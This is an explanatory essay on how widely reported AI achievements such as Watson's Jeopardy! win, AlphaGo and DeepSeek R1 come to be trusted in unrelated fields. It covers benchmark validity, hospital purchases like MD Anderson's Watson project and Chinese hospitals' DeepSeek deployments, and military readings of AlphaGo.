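# How headline AI achievements become trust in unrelated high-stakes domains

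## From a public success to a purchase in another field

Credit transfer means treating the trust an AI system earned in one field as a reason to rely on a system in another. Hospitals bought IBM's Watson after it won a television quiz in 2011, and other hospitals installed the Chinese language model DeepSeek after it drew wide publicity in 2025. In each case, the system's public success was in a different activity from the one the hospitals wanted it for. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), warns that claims based on narrow tests increasingly influence regulation, investment and the use of models in critical systems.

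The process starts with a *headline achievement*, a widely reported AI success in a contest, exam, benchmark or open problem, such as the chess match that IBM's Deep Blue won against Garry Kasparov in 1997. The *target domain* is the field in which somebody means to use a system, such as oncology for a program that drafts treatment plans for tumours. *Capability credit* is people's belief that a system is capable, based on what they have seen it do. A newspaper reader who decided in 1997 that Deep Blue was clever gave it capability credit. It would have been *credit transfer* if that reader had then trusted an IBM program to plan a hospital's staffing because of the chess match.

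The strongest headline achievements of late 2026 are in mathematics. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) lists results from May onwards, ending with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) recounts that the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November with Anthropic's model Claude and released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Some people were already transferring credit from mathematics to other fields in early October, when *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026) reported that they expected AI to "solve physics" and cure cancer soon.

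Many headline achievements are scores on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. An example would be several hundred physics questions with an answer key. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report such results as if they were capabilities. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a stricter definition, taken from philosophy, in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A single score is a sample of performance, and somebody still has to infer the capability from it.

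Psychologists distinguish two kinds of validity, and a test can lack either. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. A reading test has low construct validity if pupils can pass it by matching words in the question to words in the text. Benchmarks need construct validity because, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out, they measure abstract qualities indirectly, unlike a ruler. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) distinguishes a test's surface plausibility from its coverage, since a test may look right and still leave out important parts of the ability. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score forecasts performance in the target domain. A bar exam has predictive validity if high scorers later make fewer mistakes in clients' cases. A test can measure a real ability well and still be a poor predictor of performance in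 a job that depends mostly on something else.

### The inference in four steps

A buyer who goes from a headline to a purchase relies on four claims, usually without separating them:

1. The system succeeded at task A.
2. Success at A shows a general ability.
3. The product on sale has that ability.
4. The ability suffices for task B under B's conditions.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a current version. A base model, meaning the general-purpose model underneath a product, scores highly on a broad set of tests. Evaluators read the score as general reasoning. A firm then expects a product built on the model to do professional work, and expects human reviewers to improve the result. Reynolds's main point is that good evidence for each link does not amount to good evidence for the chain. If C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, and Warr(C) means that C has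 enough support for its declared use, then

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁).

Evidence that supports two inferences separately does not support chaining them, because the study behind C₁ may end with a different system, or different cases, from those the study behind C₂ starts with.

### How the inference fails

Sometimes a system solves task A by a method that is good for little else. Deep Blue's brute-force search of chess positions, for example, was no help in reading a patient's chart. Systems that learn from data can be narrow in a less visible way. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes shortcut learning, in which a program picks up statistical regularities that give right answers on the test for the wrong reasons. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained systems to detect the disease in chest X-rays, using images of infected patients from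 one source and images of uninfected patients from another. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* presents evidence that the detectors relied on such differences, for instance in how the images were made, instead of on signs of disease.

Newer models have the problem too. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested four leading models on the questions from six image and video benchmarks without showing them the pictures. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had reached with the pictures, so a model that had answered 60 questions in 100 correctly would still get 42 to 48 right. On individual benchmarks they kept between 60% and 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end. The pictures did add some accuracy, and the models may still read scans well, but a hospital cannot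 tell from the headline score how much of it came from reading scans.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, makes a related argument about mathematics. The proof relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formalized mathematics, and medicine has nothing comparable. Marcus quotes Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the problem "doesn't help you negotiate a contract better". A proof checker gives a kind of certainty that is rarely available in medicine or law. But Marcus's argument rests on how one proof was produced, and only measurement can show whether success in mathematics predicts performance elsewhere.

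Even when a system succeeds without shortcuts, a claim about its ability needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One can reasonably conclude that the system can answer linear-algebra questions from a textbook, since the techniques overlap. The claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is much bolder, because human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, which Olympiad scores do little to measure.

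Reynolds traces the difficulty to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed that the same observations fit rival generalizations. A model's correct answers on a legal test are equally consistent with general legal reasoning, an ability to answer legal questions when given the relevant text, and recognition of patterns in questions from familiar sources. More questions of the same kind may never distinguish between these explanations.

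A benchmark's name often suggests the broadest reading of its results. Mitchell notes that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test, as with the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and that headlines like "Computers are getting better than humans at reading" followed. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that Raji and colleagues judged it "ultimately dangerous and deceptive" to present a benchmark as general purpose, partly because false impressions of performance can lead people to misuse a model.

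People have a sensible reason to generalize from success at a game. Sala and Gobet (2017) note in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that chess masters appear to be more intelligent on average than the general population, so learning that a stranger plays master-level chess gives some reason to expect good work from that person elsewhere. But this correlation was observed in people, not chess computers. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, describes a wider mismatch between how AI models behave in tests and the assumptions that evaluators inherited from testing people. For example, small changes to an input can noticeably change a model's performance, even when they aren't intended to trick it.

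The product may also be a different system from the one in the news. In December 2024 ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, announced that a preview of OpenAI's model o3 had scored 76%, and 88% with the limits on computing power lifted. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium on the same puzzles. OpenAI confirmed that the two models were different. The released one had less computing power available to its users, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and product use, and the preview's training data had included 75% of the benchmark's dataset. The 53% is slightly low because the model returned no result for 7 of the 100 puzzles and ARC Prize marked those as wrong. Even so, a buyer who remembered only "o3" and "88%" would have greatly overestimated the product's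 score.

Finally, task B may have different inputs, users and consequences of error. Reynolds proposes comparing the test with the intended use on five points, and gives the example of a law firm that wants AI to draft research memos.

| | Benchmark result | Use in the law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One named version of a model | Model, search index, prompts and lawyers' review together |
| Population of cases | Unseen questions written to fixed templates | Two kinds of research request that the firm receives |
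| Conditions | The test's prompt, tools and scorer | The firm's database and review instructions |
| Outcome | A correct answer | A substantive defect left in the final memo |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

A model could answer 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text, and lawyers could catch 99% of the invented citations in its drafts, yet one memo in five could still omit a precedent that settles the point. The model didn't have to search for cases in the test, and the lawyers checked only the citations that appeared in the drafts. In a similar real case, vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (false or invented output) because the tools drew on a trusted database. Magesh and colleagues, whose study Reynolds cites, then found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries to two leading products.

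The chain can break even when all five points match. Let S be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft and Z the state of the memo after review. Then

P(Z | S) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, S) · P(D = d | S).

The formula requires the share of defective drafts that reviewers catch from systems with that particular score. A firm usually knows only the share they catch from all systems, P(Z | D). Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems draft 200 memos each. The high scorer produces 10 defective drafts, mostly with omissions that are hard to notice, and reviewers catch 6. The low scorer produces 90, mostly with invented citations, and reviewers catch 84. Reviewers catch 90% of the defective drafts overall, which suggests that they will miss one of the high scorer's 10, but they miss four.

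Four bad memos matter more in some fields than in others. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* notes that the same result has a different significance in healthcare or criminal justice than in entertainment recommendations.

### Near and far transfer

Psychologists call it near transfer when a skill carries over between closely related domains, and far transfer when the domains are only loosely related. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) gives the example of studying algebra to get better at geometry (near) or Chinese (far). For AI, going from simulated diagnosis to a clinic is near transfer. After DeepMind's program AlphaGo won at Go, some military writers drew conclusions about military command, which would require far transfer.

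In people, far transfer, where training in one skill improves unrelated skills, seems not to happen. Gobet and Sala combined 14 meta-analyses, with 21,968 participants, of memory training, video games, chess, music and similar programmes. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations in the raw results, but fell to zero once they corrected for publication bias and compared trainees only with people who had done some other activity. Near transfer, to similar skills, remained after controlling for placebo effects. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* summarizes an old theory of Thorndike and Woodworth that fits this pattern, in which skills transfer to the degree that two domains share features. Not every psychologist accepts a single figure for far transfer. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) lists nine dimensions along which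 transfer can vary, including the field of knowledge and the physical and social setting. It finds substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions and no evidence either way under others.

These studies are only partly relevant to credit transfer. They test whether practice at one task improves performance at another, while a buyer wants to know whether success at one task is a sign of ability at another. Chess skill can be a sign of intelligence even if chess lessons don't make people more intelligent. A language model has also learned from text about law, medicine and chess together, so its skill in one need not have come from another.

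The nine dimensions are more useful to a buyer than the zero because they show how two settings that look similar can still differ in some respects. A simulated case and a clinic both involve medicine, but only the clinic has patients who forget to mention a symptom and nurses who have two minutes to read the answer.

Trusting an AI system because of its success on another task is reasonable when the two tasks share most of their inputs and steps, the buyer gets the same system that succeeded, and somebody will notice mistakes before they do harm. A software company that has seen a model repair public code can fairly safely let it repair the company's own code under the same automatic tests. When the tasks differ more, a headline success can still be a good reason to run a trial. Salaudeen and colleagues grant that methods which improve results on several benchmarks also tend to improve results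 on new, real-world tasks. That gives a hospital some reason to think a trial is worthwhile, but no estimate of how many errors to expect on its wards.

### Three tests of influence

A purchase can follow a headline without being influenced by it. Three kinds of evidence help show whether there was an influence: the timing, the reasons the buyer or seller wrote down, and the evidence from the target domain that existed when the buyer decided.

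Timing is the easiest evidence of a headline's influence to check, but also the weakest. A headline cannot have caused a decision that came before it, and a buyer with no earlier plans who acts within weeks of one may have been influenced by it. Because large organizations negotiate for months, contract dates can make that influence look more or less likely than it was. The date when the buyer first asked for a system or changed an existing plan is more reliable. When spending on AI is already rising, some purchases will fall just after a headline by chance.

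Buyers' written reasons are stronger evidence, because a tender, a budget request or a board's minutes may name the achievement outright. A document written before the decision is better evidence than a press release issued afterwards, when the buyer may mention the achievement only to be associated with a famous name. Sellers' documents are weaker evidence of why customers bought. An advertisement that cites an exam pass is evidence that the seller expected the exam to persuade customers, but not that it persuaded any.

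To check for evidence from the target domain, a reader can start with the questions Stanford HAI recommends to policymakers: what exactly is the claim, what was tested, and do the two match? As Reynolds explains, a law firm can sample its own research requests, measure the defects in the final memos and approve the tool on that basis, without taking a view on whether the underlying model has general legal ability. A buyer with such a study did not need the headline, even if the press release mentions it. A buyer without one relied on something else, which may have been the headline, the price, a persuasive demonstration, an existing contract with the seller or the fear of falling behind a rival.

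The evidence that a headline AI achievement influenced a purchase is strong when the buyer changed its plans soon after the headline, cited it in a document written before the decision, and had no relevant test from its own field. Many purchases leave no public documents from before the decision. In those cases, outsiders can usually establish at most the order of events and what evidence existed at the time.

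## Hospitals that bought after a headline: Watson, DeepMind and DeepSeek

The best publicly documented case of a hospital buying AI after a headline is the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which hired IBM in 2012 to turn Watson into an adviser on cancer treatment. Auditors at the University of Texas, which the hospital belongs to, later examined the contracts and published their findings. The evidence is less complete for IBM's sales to other cancer hospitals and for the spread of DeepSeek in China. DeepMind made its agreement with a London hospital before its famous victory at Go, though the agreement is often remembered as a similar case.

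### How Watson won

*Jeopardy!* is an American television quiz in which three contestants race to press a buzzer and lose money for wrong answers. IBM chose it partly for publicity. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) recounts that the company's research division wanted a challenge that would attract as much interest as Deep Blue's chess and be relevant to IBM's business. The paper lists health care, customer support and regulatory compliance as possible uses of the technology, so IBM was already considering medicine before Watson won on the show.

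Watson first analysed the clue to identify the type of answer needed, such as a country or a chess move, and split complicated clues into simpler ones. It then searched a large store of text for possible answers and looked for further evidence on each. Many scoring programs rated that evidence, and a statistical model combined the ratings into a probability that each answer was right. IBM had trained the model on about 25,000 clues from old broadcasts, along with their correct answers. Watson pressed the buzzer only when its best answer was probable enough.

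Knowing when not to answer was a large part of the skill. Suppose a program knows the answers to 40 questions in 100 and attempts 50. With perfect confidence scores, it attempts all 40 that it knows, so 80% of its attempts are right. With meaningless scores, it gets about 20 right, or 40%. Ferrucci and colleagues estimated that a champion-level system would have to attempt about 70% of the clues and get more than 80% of those right, taking no more than three seconds on each.

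Every old quiz clue came with a right answer, whereas oncologists often disagree about a treatment and cannot find out afterwards whether the alternative would have worked better for that patient. Watson could also skip clues it was likely to get wrong, while doctors most want advice on difficult cases. Even for the quiz, Watson's developers wrote that a small number of games would not give statistically meaningful results on how well the system answered questions.

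Watson won the February 2011 *Jeopardy!* match with $77,147, against $24,000 and $21,600 for the two former champions (Scientific American, *Paging Dr. Watson*). The day after the last broadcast, IBM (2011) announced a research agreement with Nuance, a maker of speech-recognition software, to adapt Watson for diagnosing and treating patients. The companies expected to sell products within 18 to 24 months, and doctors at Columbia University and the University of Maryland were helping to identify medical uses for the system. The announcement cited no test of Watson on medical questions.

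Companies seldom settle a multi-year agreement overnight, so IBM probably timed the announcement to follow the broadcast, expecting the quiz to help it in medicine.

### MD Anderson's $62 million project

IBM and MD Anderson signed their first contract in June 2012 (McCallion, 2017, *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project*). They planned to build an "Oncology Expert Advisor" that would read a patient's records, compare them with the medical literature and treatment guidelines, and suggest treatments and suitable clinical trials. They planned to start with one group of blood cancers, the myelodysplastic syndromes. The hospital later added five types of leukaemia, and then lung cancer.

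MD Anderson (2013) announced the project on 18 October 2013, saying it was using Watson in "its mission to eradicate cancer". The Texas Tribune began its story on the news conference with Watson's winning streak on *Jeopardy!*. At the conference, leukaemia specialist Courtney DiNardo demonstrated the system, which held data on 25,000 leukaemia cases, and stressed that clinicians would make the final decisions. In November, MD Anderson's *The future of cancer treatment and research* (2013) told patients that the hospital's doctors would "soon" be using the adviser.

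They never used it in routine care. By September 2016 the hospital had spent $62.1 million on the project. Ars Technica reports that about $39 million went to IBM and nearly $23 million to the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which was supposed to write a business plan for any products. The trade magazine CIO puts PwC's share at just over $21 million.

The University of Texas auditors were mainly concerned with how the hospital had bought these services. The hospital had awarded most of the agreements without competitive bidding. The auditors examined six non-competitive purchases worth $51.4 million in total and found that the hospital had not formally justified two of them. Someone without the proper authority had signed a contract change, and some fees were just below the threshold for approval by the university's Board of Regents. The hospital paid invoices whether or not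 the contractors had delivered the services, and it spent donations it had not yet received, which left the project $11.59 million in deficit.

The project had also bypassed the hospital's IT department. Its leader, Lynda Chin, argued that it was research, so the rules for IT projects did not apply. She questioned the auditors' objectivity and said the IT managers had accepted the arrangement by never asking for anything else. The university's chancellor, William McRaven, conceded that the hospital had paid contractors for unfinished work, but said that research goals shift, often making a contract's original terms moot. The records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the revised goals.

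The auditors expressly gave no opinion on the system's scientific basis or abilities, which an outside consultant was reviewing separately, so their findings don't show whether the software was any good. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes their statement that in September 2016 the system was "not in clinical use" and that nobody had piloted it outside MD Anderson. The hospital had also replaced its medical-records software that year, and the project team had not adapted the adviser to it.

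In its reply, which Engadget's *Watson-based cancer project paused after running aground* prints in full, IBM emphasized that the report was about procurement, not the value of the system. It added that Watson had "achieved 90% accuracy in lung cancer decision support", citing the auditors' report. The auditors got that figure from cancer doctors at the hospital, who told them that the system's accuracy in an internal pilot was "near 90 percent" and that it needed significant updating before further testing. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* describes the figure as the rate at which the system's recommendations agreed with experts. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients the pilot covered and who the experts were.

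IBM also called the project a success and said MD Anderson could probably have deployed the system. That is hard to reconcile with IBM's own agreement with the hospital, which described the system as "not ready for human investigational or clinical use" and prohibited using it to treat patients, except for testing.

### Did the quiz sell the project?

The timing is only weak evidence that the match led to the contract. Sixteen months between the two is a reasonable gap for a large organization that became interested after the broadcast. But MD Anderson also changed leadership in 2011, when Ronald DePinho became president and Chin, who is married to him, joined the hospital. New leaders often start ambitious projects, and DePinho launched a programme against eight types of cancer in the autumn of 2012.

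The written reasons are weaker evidence than they look. MD Anderson's announcement mentions the "triumph" on *Jeopardy!*, but it appeared 16 months after the contract. The passage also closely matches one in *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, in which Memorial Sloan Kettering, another cancer hospital, announced its work with IBM in early 2013. Both passages have the heading "Watson: Then and Now", mention the quiz show, and credit Watson with a 240% improvement in performance since then. The passage was evidently IBM's standard text for presenting Watson, so it doesn't show why MD Anderson chose the system.

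Chin gave a different reason in Texas Medical Center's *IBM Watson Joins MD Anderson in Cancer Fight* (2014). Chin argued that no human mind could keep up with the medical literature, and that a good adviser could spread expert knowledge beyond specialist centres, where most cancer patients are treated. In the same article, Steve Gold, an IBM vice president, attributed the partnership to two "big, bold visions" coming together. The article credits Watson's computing power for the quiz win, but it doesn't quote Chin or Gold giving the win as a reason for the project.

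Money may have mattered too. In *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, Dinsmore quotes a contract term under which the hospital would pay IBM about a third of the value it gained from a working system, and at least $450,000 a month. Dinsmore, a harsh critic of the project, infers that MD Anderson hoped to attract more clinical trials, which drug companies usually pay for. A donor had also pledged $50 million, which could have made the cost less of a concern.

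The hospital must have had very little evidence from oncology in June 2012, because IBM and its partners didn't launch their first commercial Watson products for medicine until the following February. Watson's fame in 2012 rested almost entirely on the quiz, so the quiz probably helped IBM get a hearing, but the public documents don't show how much it mattered compared with the other motives.

MD Anderson could fairly describe its project as a trial, but it was a mistake to expand the trial without requiring results. The hospital extended the contract 12 times and moved on to new cancers before it had put the first version into clinical use.

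Some of the problems, such as the change of records software, had nothing to do with Watson's abilities. But Chin later told the health news site STAT about several that the quiz could not have revealed. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of STAT's 2017 investigation, recounts them. Doctors' notes were full of abbreviations, mistakes and personal shorthand, and the team spent many hours trying to extract usable information from them. Chin called the shortage of data a showstopper. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to find the small groups who respond differently to a drug, and Watson had no network of hospitals to supply more.

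### Watson for Oncology

IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it around the world. It is easy to confuse with MD Anderson's adviser, which also used the Watson name and gave advice on cancer treatment but was never used outside that hospital.

According to Scientific American, the treatment recommendations in Watson for Oncology came entirely from a couple of dozen Sloan Kettering doctors. They decided what information about a patient the program needed and which treatment it should recommend. The program searched the literature only to find articles that supported or explained a recommendation. In early 2013, Sloan Kettering had made the training sound mostly like reading. It announced that Watson had taken in more than 600,000 pieces of medical evidence and two million pages of text, and that the hospital's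 staff were training it on an initial 1,500 lung cancer cases.

Watson is a clear example of a product without the ability that made headlines. It became famous on television for finding its own answers in a mass of text, but in the clinic it mainly applied answers that doctors had already supplied, and searching was secondary.

STAT's reporters watched three oncologists and five IBM engineers prepare the program for bladder cancer. The program displayed its first choice of treatment in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red. For patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, the doctors had little research to go on and struggled to choose the colours. One of them, Marisa Kollmeier, said that without evidence "you don't know if something should be in green". Another trainer, Andrew Seidman, defended using the hospital's own judgement, which Seidman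 called "bias", because it rested on experience with a very large number of patients.

Some customers credited the program they had bought with knowledge it did not have. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients that the program was like "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a hospital group in New Jersey believed that its database showed how clinicians around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had worked best.

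By 2017 more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson. Only two were in the United States, and IBM did more business in India and Southeast Asia. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

#### What the concordance studies measured

Most public research on Watson for Oncology consisted of concordance studies, in which doctors compared its recommendations with their own for the same patients. Agreement was as high as 96% for some cancers in some countries, but about 33% in an unpublished Danish study.

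A program that usually agrees with doctors can still be clearly better or clearly worse than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 patients has one best treatment, that the doctors choose it for 80 of them, and that the program agrees with the doctors on 90. If the doctors were right in all 10 disagreements, the program found the best treatment for only 70 patients. If the program was right in all 10, it found the best treatment for 90. Finding out whether the program is better or worse requires following patients to see how they fare, and by 2017 IBM had not completed any study of its program's effect on patients.

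Andrew Norden, who had just left his job as a senior health executive at IBM, dismissed the demand for a clinical trial by asking whether anybody had run a randomized trial of parachutes. The comparison is weak because jumping without a parachute is almost always fatal, while cancer patients without Watson usually still had an oncologist.

The hospitals where this was not so had the best case for buying. At UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no cancer specialists, general doctors followed the program's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Advice from Sloan Kettering's experts may well have been better than what those patients would otherwise have had. At Manipal Hospitals in India, S. P. Somashekhar valued the program because the board of 20 doctors that reviewed difficult cases could discuss only one in six.

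Elsewhere the advice often suited local conditions poorly. South Korean researchers found that the national insurance system did not cover the treatment the program recommended most often for breast cancer. Taewoo Kang, a surgeon in Busan, sometimes saw it recommend a drug for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, citing a study of patients whose cancer had spread there.

More serious reports followed in 2018, when STAT described internal IBM presentations about "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations that specialists had found. According to the presentations, the cause was training on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records. In the best-known example, Watson recommended a drug that can cause severe bleeding for a hypothetical patient who was already bleeding severely. IBM gave up most of its health business in 2022 by selling Watson Health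 to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative.

The evidence that *Jeopardy!* influenced these purchases is mixed. IBM kept using Watson's fame in years of celebrity advertisements. But the hospitals bought several years after the match, and the endorsement of a leading cancer centre was a much more relevant reason to trust the product. Uhn Lee, who ran the program at Gil Medical Center in South Korea, explained the purchase differently, saying that AI would eventually reach every field of medicine, so the hospital might as well start early.

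The oncologists at the Danish hospital dropped the project after their own comparison showed that the product did not fit the way they practised, though it did not show which side was right.

### DeepMind and the Royal Free

DeepMind's work with the Royal Free, a hospital trust in London, shows how hindsight can mislead. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In the following months, the British press reported that DeepMind had obtained the records of about 1.6 million Royal Free patients. Because the reports followed the match, people can easily remember the match as the reason the hospital trusted the company.

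The Royal Free signed its data agreement with DeepMind at the end of September 2015, more than five months before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, so the match could not have influenced the decision. AlphaGo's earlier, private match against the European champion Fan Hui also came after the signing, in October, and did not become public until January 2016.

The app that came out of the agreement, Streams, did not use AI either. It alerted doctors and nurses when a patient's blood test showed signs of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. It checked for this with a formula that the National Health Service already required hospitals to use, which compares a patient's latest level of creatinine, a waste product, with earlier levels. DeepMind's contribution was to get the alert and the patient's other results onto a clinician's phone quickly.

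In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law in how it handed over the records. This was a serious privacy failure, but the hospital had not relied on a game-playing program to diagnose patients.

DeepMind was well known before AlphaGo because Google had bought it in 2014 and its programs had learned to play Atari video games. That reputation may have helped it with the Royal Free. The dates rule out only the Go match as an influence on the hospital, and an outsider cannot tell whether the earlier fame mattered without the hospital's internal papers from 2015.

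DeepMind did develop AI for other London hospitals, including a system to detect eye disease. It announced that project in July 2016, after AlphaGo's victory, so AlphaGo could have had some influence on it. Scientific American mentions the victory and the London hospital projects in consecutive paragraphs. This is harmless in a survey of IBM's competitors, but a reader could easily conclude that the victory had led to the projects.

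### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched a leading OpenAI model on mathematics and programming benchmarks, reportedly at a much lower cost, and within a week the news caused a sharp fall in American technology shares. Hospitals began installing R1 almost immediately.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues, in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and WeChat accounts of the 100 top-ranked hospitals in China. By 28 June 2025 they had found 58 deployments in 48 of them. The first was on 10 February, at the Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University, three weeks after R1 came out. By 10 March there were 37 deployments in 33 hospitals. (The paper's abstract gives "37 hospitals" for that month, but its detailed results make clear that 37 is the number of deployments.)

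The 58 deployments often had several intended uses each. Hospitals meant 35 of them to help with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatments or drugs. Less risky uses included clinical documentation, in 29 deployments, and coordinating appointments, in 28.

The hospitals published little about testing. Only 21 of the 58 disclosures (36%) clearly mentioned an assessment before deployment, and only 13 (22%) gave any results. None explained what cases the hospital had used or how it had calculated its figures. Only five (9%) named any risks.

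The accuracy figures that hospitals did publish were high, from 90% to 100% for diagnosis and from 85% to 95% for treatment recommendations. In academic studies that compared DeepSeek's diagnoses with a known correct answer, accuracy ranged from 62% to 88.9%. Experts rated its treatment recommendations 63.9% to 87% accurate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have tested the model on their own selected cases or adjusted it to their own work. The difference therefore doesn't prove that the hospitals exaggerated. The academic studies also had weaknesses. Most used simulated cases, and half tested 21 cases or fewer.

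None of those studies examined a system that one of the hospitals had installed. The earliest in the review appeared on 28 February, and only two appeared before April, by which time most of the 58 deployments were in place. The first hospitals to install DeepSeek therefore had almost no published research on how it handled clinical cases.

Hospitals have no obligation to describe internal evaluations on WeChat, so more than the 36% that reported an assessment may have made one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but believe that most hospitals had too little time for a thorough assessment. That seems right for February, when the first hospitals had had the model for only a few weeks, but it is less certain for those that installed it in June.

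#### Price, openness and official encouragement

DeepSeek was cheap, and the company let anyone download the model and use it commercially for free. Hospitals could run it on their own computers, so patients' records did not have to leave the building. At least 37 of the 58 deployments were private installations of this kind. The low cost and the option to keep records in-house may have removed the main obstacles to using a language model for many hospitals, regardless of what they thought of R1's mathematics scores.

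The Chinese government had also begun encouraging the use of AI in health care before the release. In November 2024 the National Health Commission published a guide that described 84 uses, and hospital managers could reasonably expect credit for adopting AI.

These explanations don't easily account for why so many hospitals acted in the same four weeks. Alibaba, another Chinese company, had offered capable models for free download since 2023, yet Jiang and colleagues note that hospitals' use of language models remained limited before 2025. Hospitals may have waited for R1 because it was better than the earlier free models, but the improvement in quality was gradual, and the guide dated from the previous autumn. Publicity probably determined the timing, even if price and openness made adoption possible.

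Publicity can lead a hospital to adopt an AI system without convincing its managers that the system is good at medicine. Jiang and colleagues describe pressure, amplified by social media, to adopt DeepSeek quickly so as not to look technologically backward. A manager who installs it for that reason is protecting the hospital's reputation and may have no opinion about whether success in mathematics carries over to diagnosis. The headline would then have influenced the decision, but not through credit transfer.

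Hospitals' own reasons for choosing DeepSeek would help to separate these motives, but the review did not study them. It recorded what each hospital used DeepSeek for and how the hospital reported the results. On the three tests of influence, the timing strongly suggests that the headline influenced hospitals, very little published medical evidence existed to justify the early decisions, and hospitals' written reasons have not been examined.

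In spring 2025 a group of researchers warned in the medical journal JAMA about the speed of adoption, asking in their title whether it was "Too Fast, Too Soon". According to Jiang and colleagues, they were concerned that hospitals were using the model in real clinical decisions without a complete evaluation. Chinese rules also concentrated on the companies that supply AI models and placed few direct duties on the hospitals that use them.

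The case for adopting DeepSeek is strongest for paperwork and scheduling. Early studies suggested that it performed about as well as established commercial models on certain medical tasks. A clinician can correct a draft discharge summary before signing it, and a badly scheduled appointment is usually only a nuisance. If a free model saves time on such work, a hospital has little reason to wait years for a trial. The argument doesn't extend to diagnosis, where a plausible mistake may go unnoticed. Some of the 58 systems may also have been installed but used too little to have much influence on treatment.

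In November 2025 the National Health Commission and other agencies continued the official push for AI by setting a goal of making AI assistance available almost everywhere in primary care by 2030. As of late 2026, a hospital that wants to adopt AI can cite this target and no longer needs a famous model as a reason, which makes it harder to attribute new purchases to any particular headline.

### What case histories cannot show

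These cases are a poor sample for estimating how often headlines lead to purchases, or how often those purchases turn out badly, because of how they became public. Auditors investigated MD Anderson because a public institution had spent $62 million and still had no working system. If a hospital's executives had watched Watson on *Jeopardy!*, asked IBM for evidence and bought nothing, there would have been no audit and probably no news story. The public knows about the Danish hospital's refusal only because a doctor there spoke to reporters.

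A project's failure doesn't show that the headline misled the buyer. Given how MD Anderson managed its contracts, it might have wasted as much money on a system with an excellent record in oncology. Success in its Watson project wouldn't have shown that doing well on a quiz predicts doing well in cancer care, either.

None of these cases shows what the hospital would have done without the headline. The DeepSeek review comes closest to a comparison, because all 100 hospitals were exposed to the same publicity and 52 of them had reported no deployment by the end of June 2025. If researchers knew which hospitals had been planning to buy a language model before January, and which had tested one, they could begin to separate those that followed the news from those that had been waiting for a cheap model.

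## Armed forces: from Go and poker to command and planning

Hospital managers left few written reasons for buying Watson or DeepSeek, but military officers have published a great deal about what AI's victories at games mean for war. However, armed forces keep many of their purchases secret and say even less about how well the systems work. It is therefore easier to trace the officers' arguments than to find out whether they led to any purchases.

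### How Chinese officers read AlphaGo

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in a match that ended on 15 March 2016. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) uses Chinese-language sources to trace the match's effect on China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). By 2 April, the journal *China Military Science* had published a summary of a workshop on the match and what it meant for command decisions. The participants came from the Academy of Military Science, which advises China's highest military body, the Central Military Commission, and from two military universities. Kania notes that the PLA usually studies other countries' wars, but in this case a game had shaped its thinking about AI.

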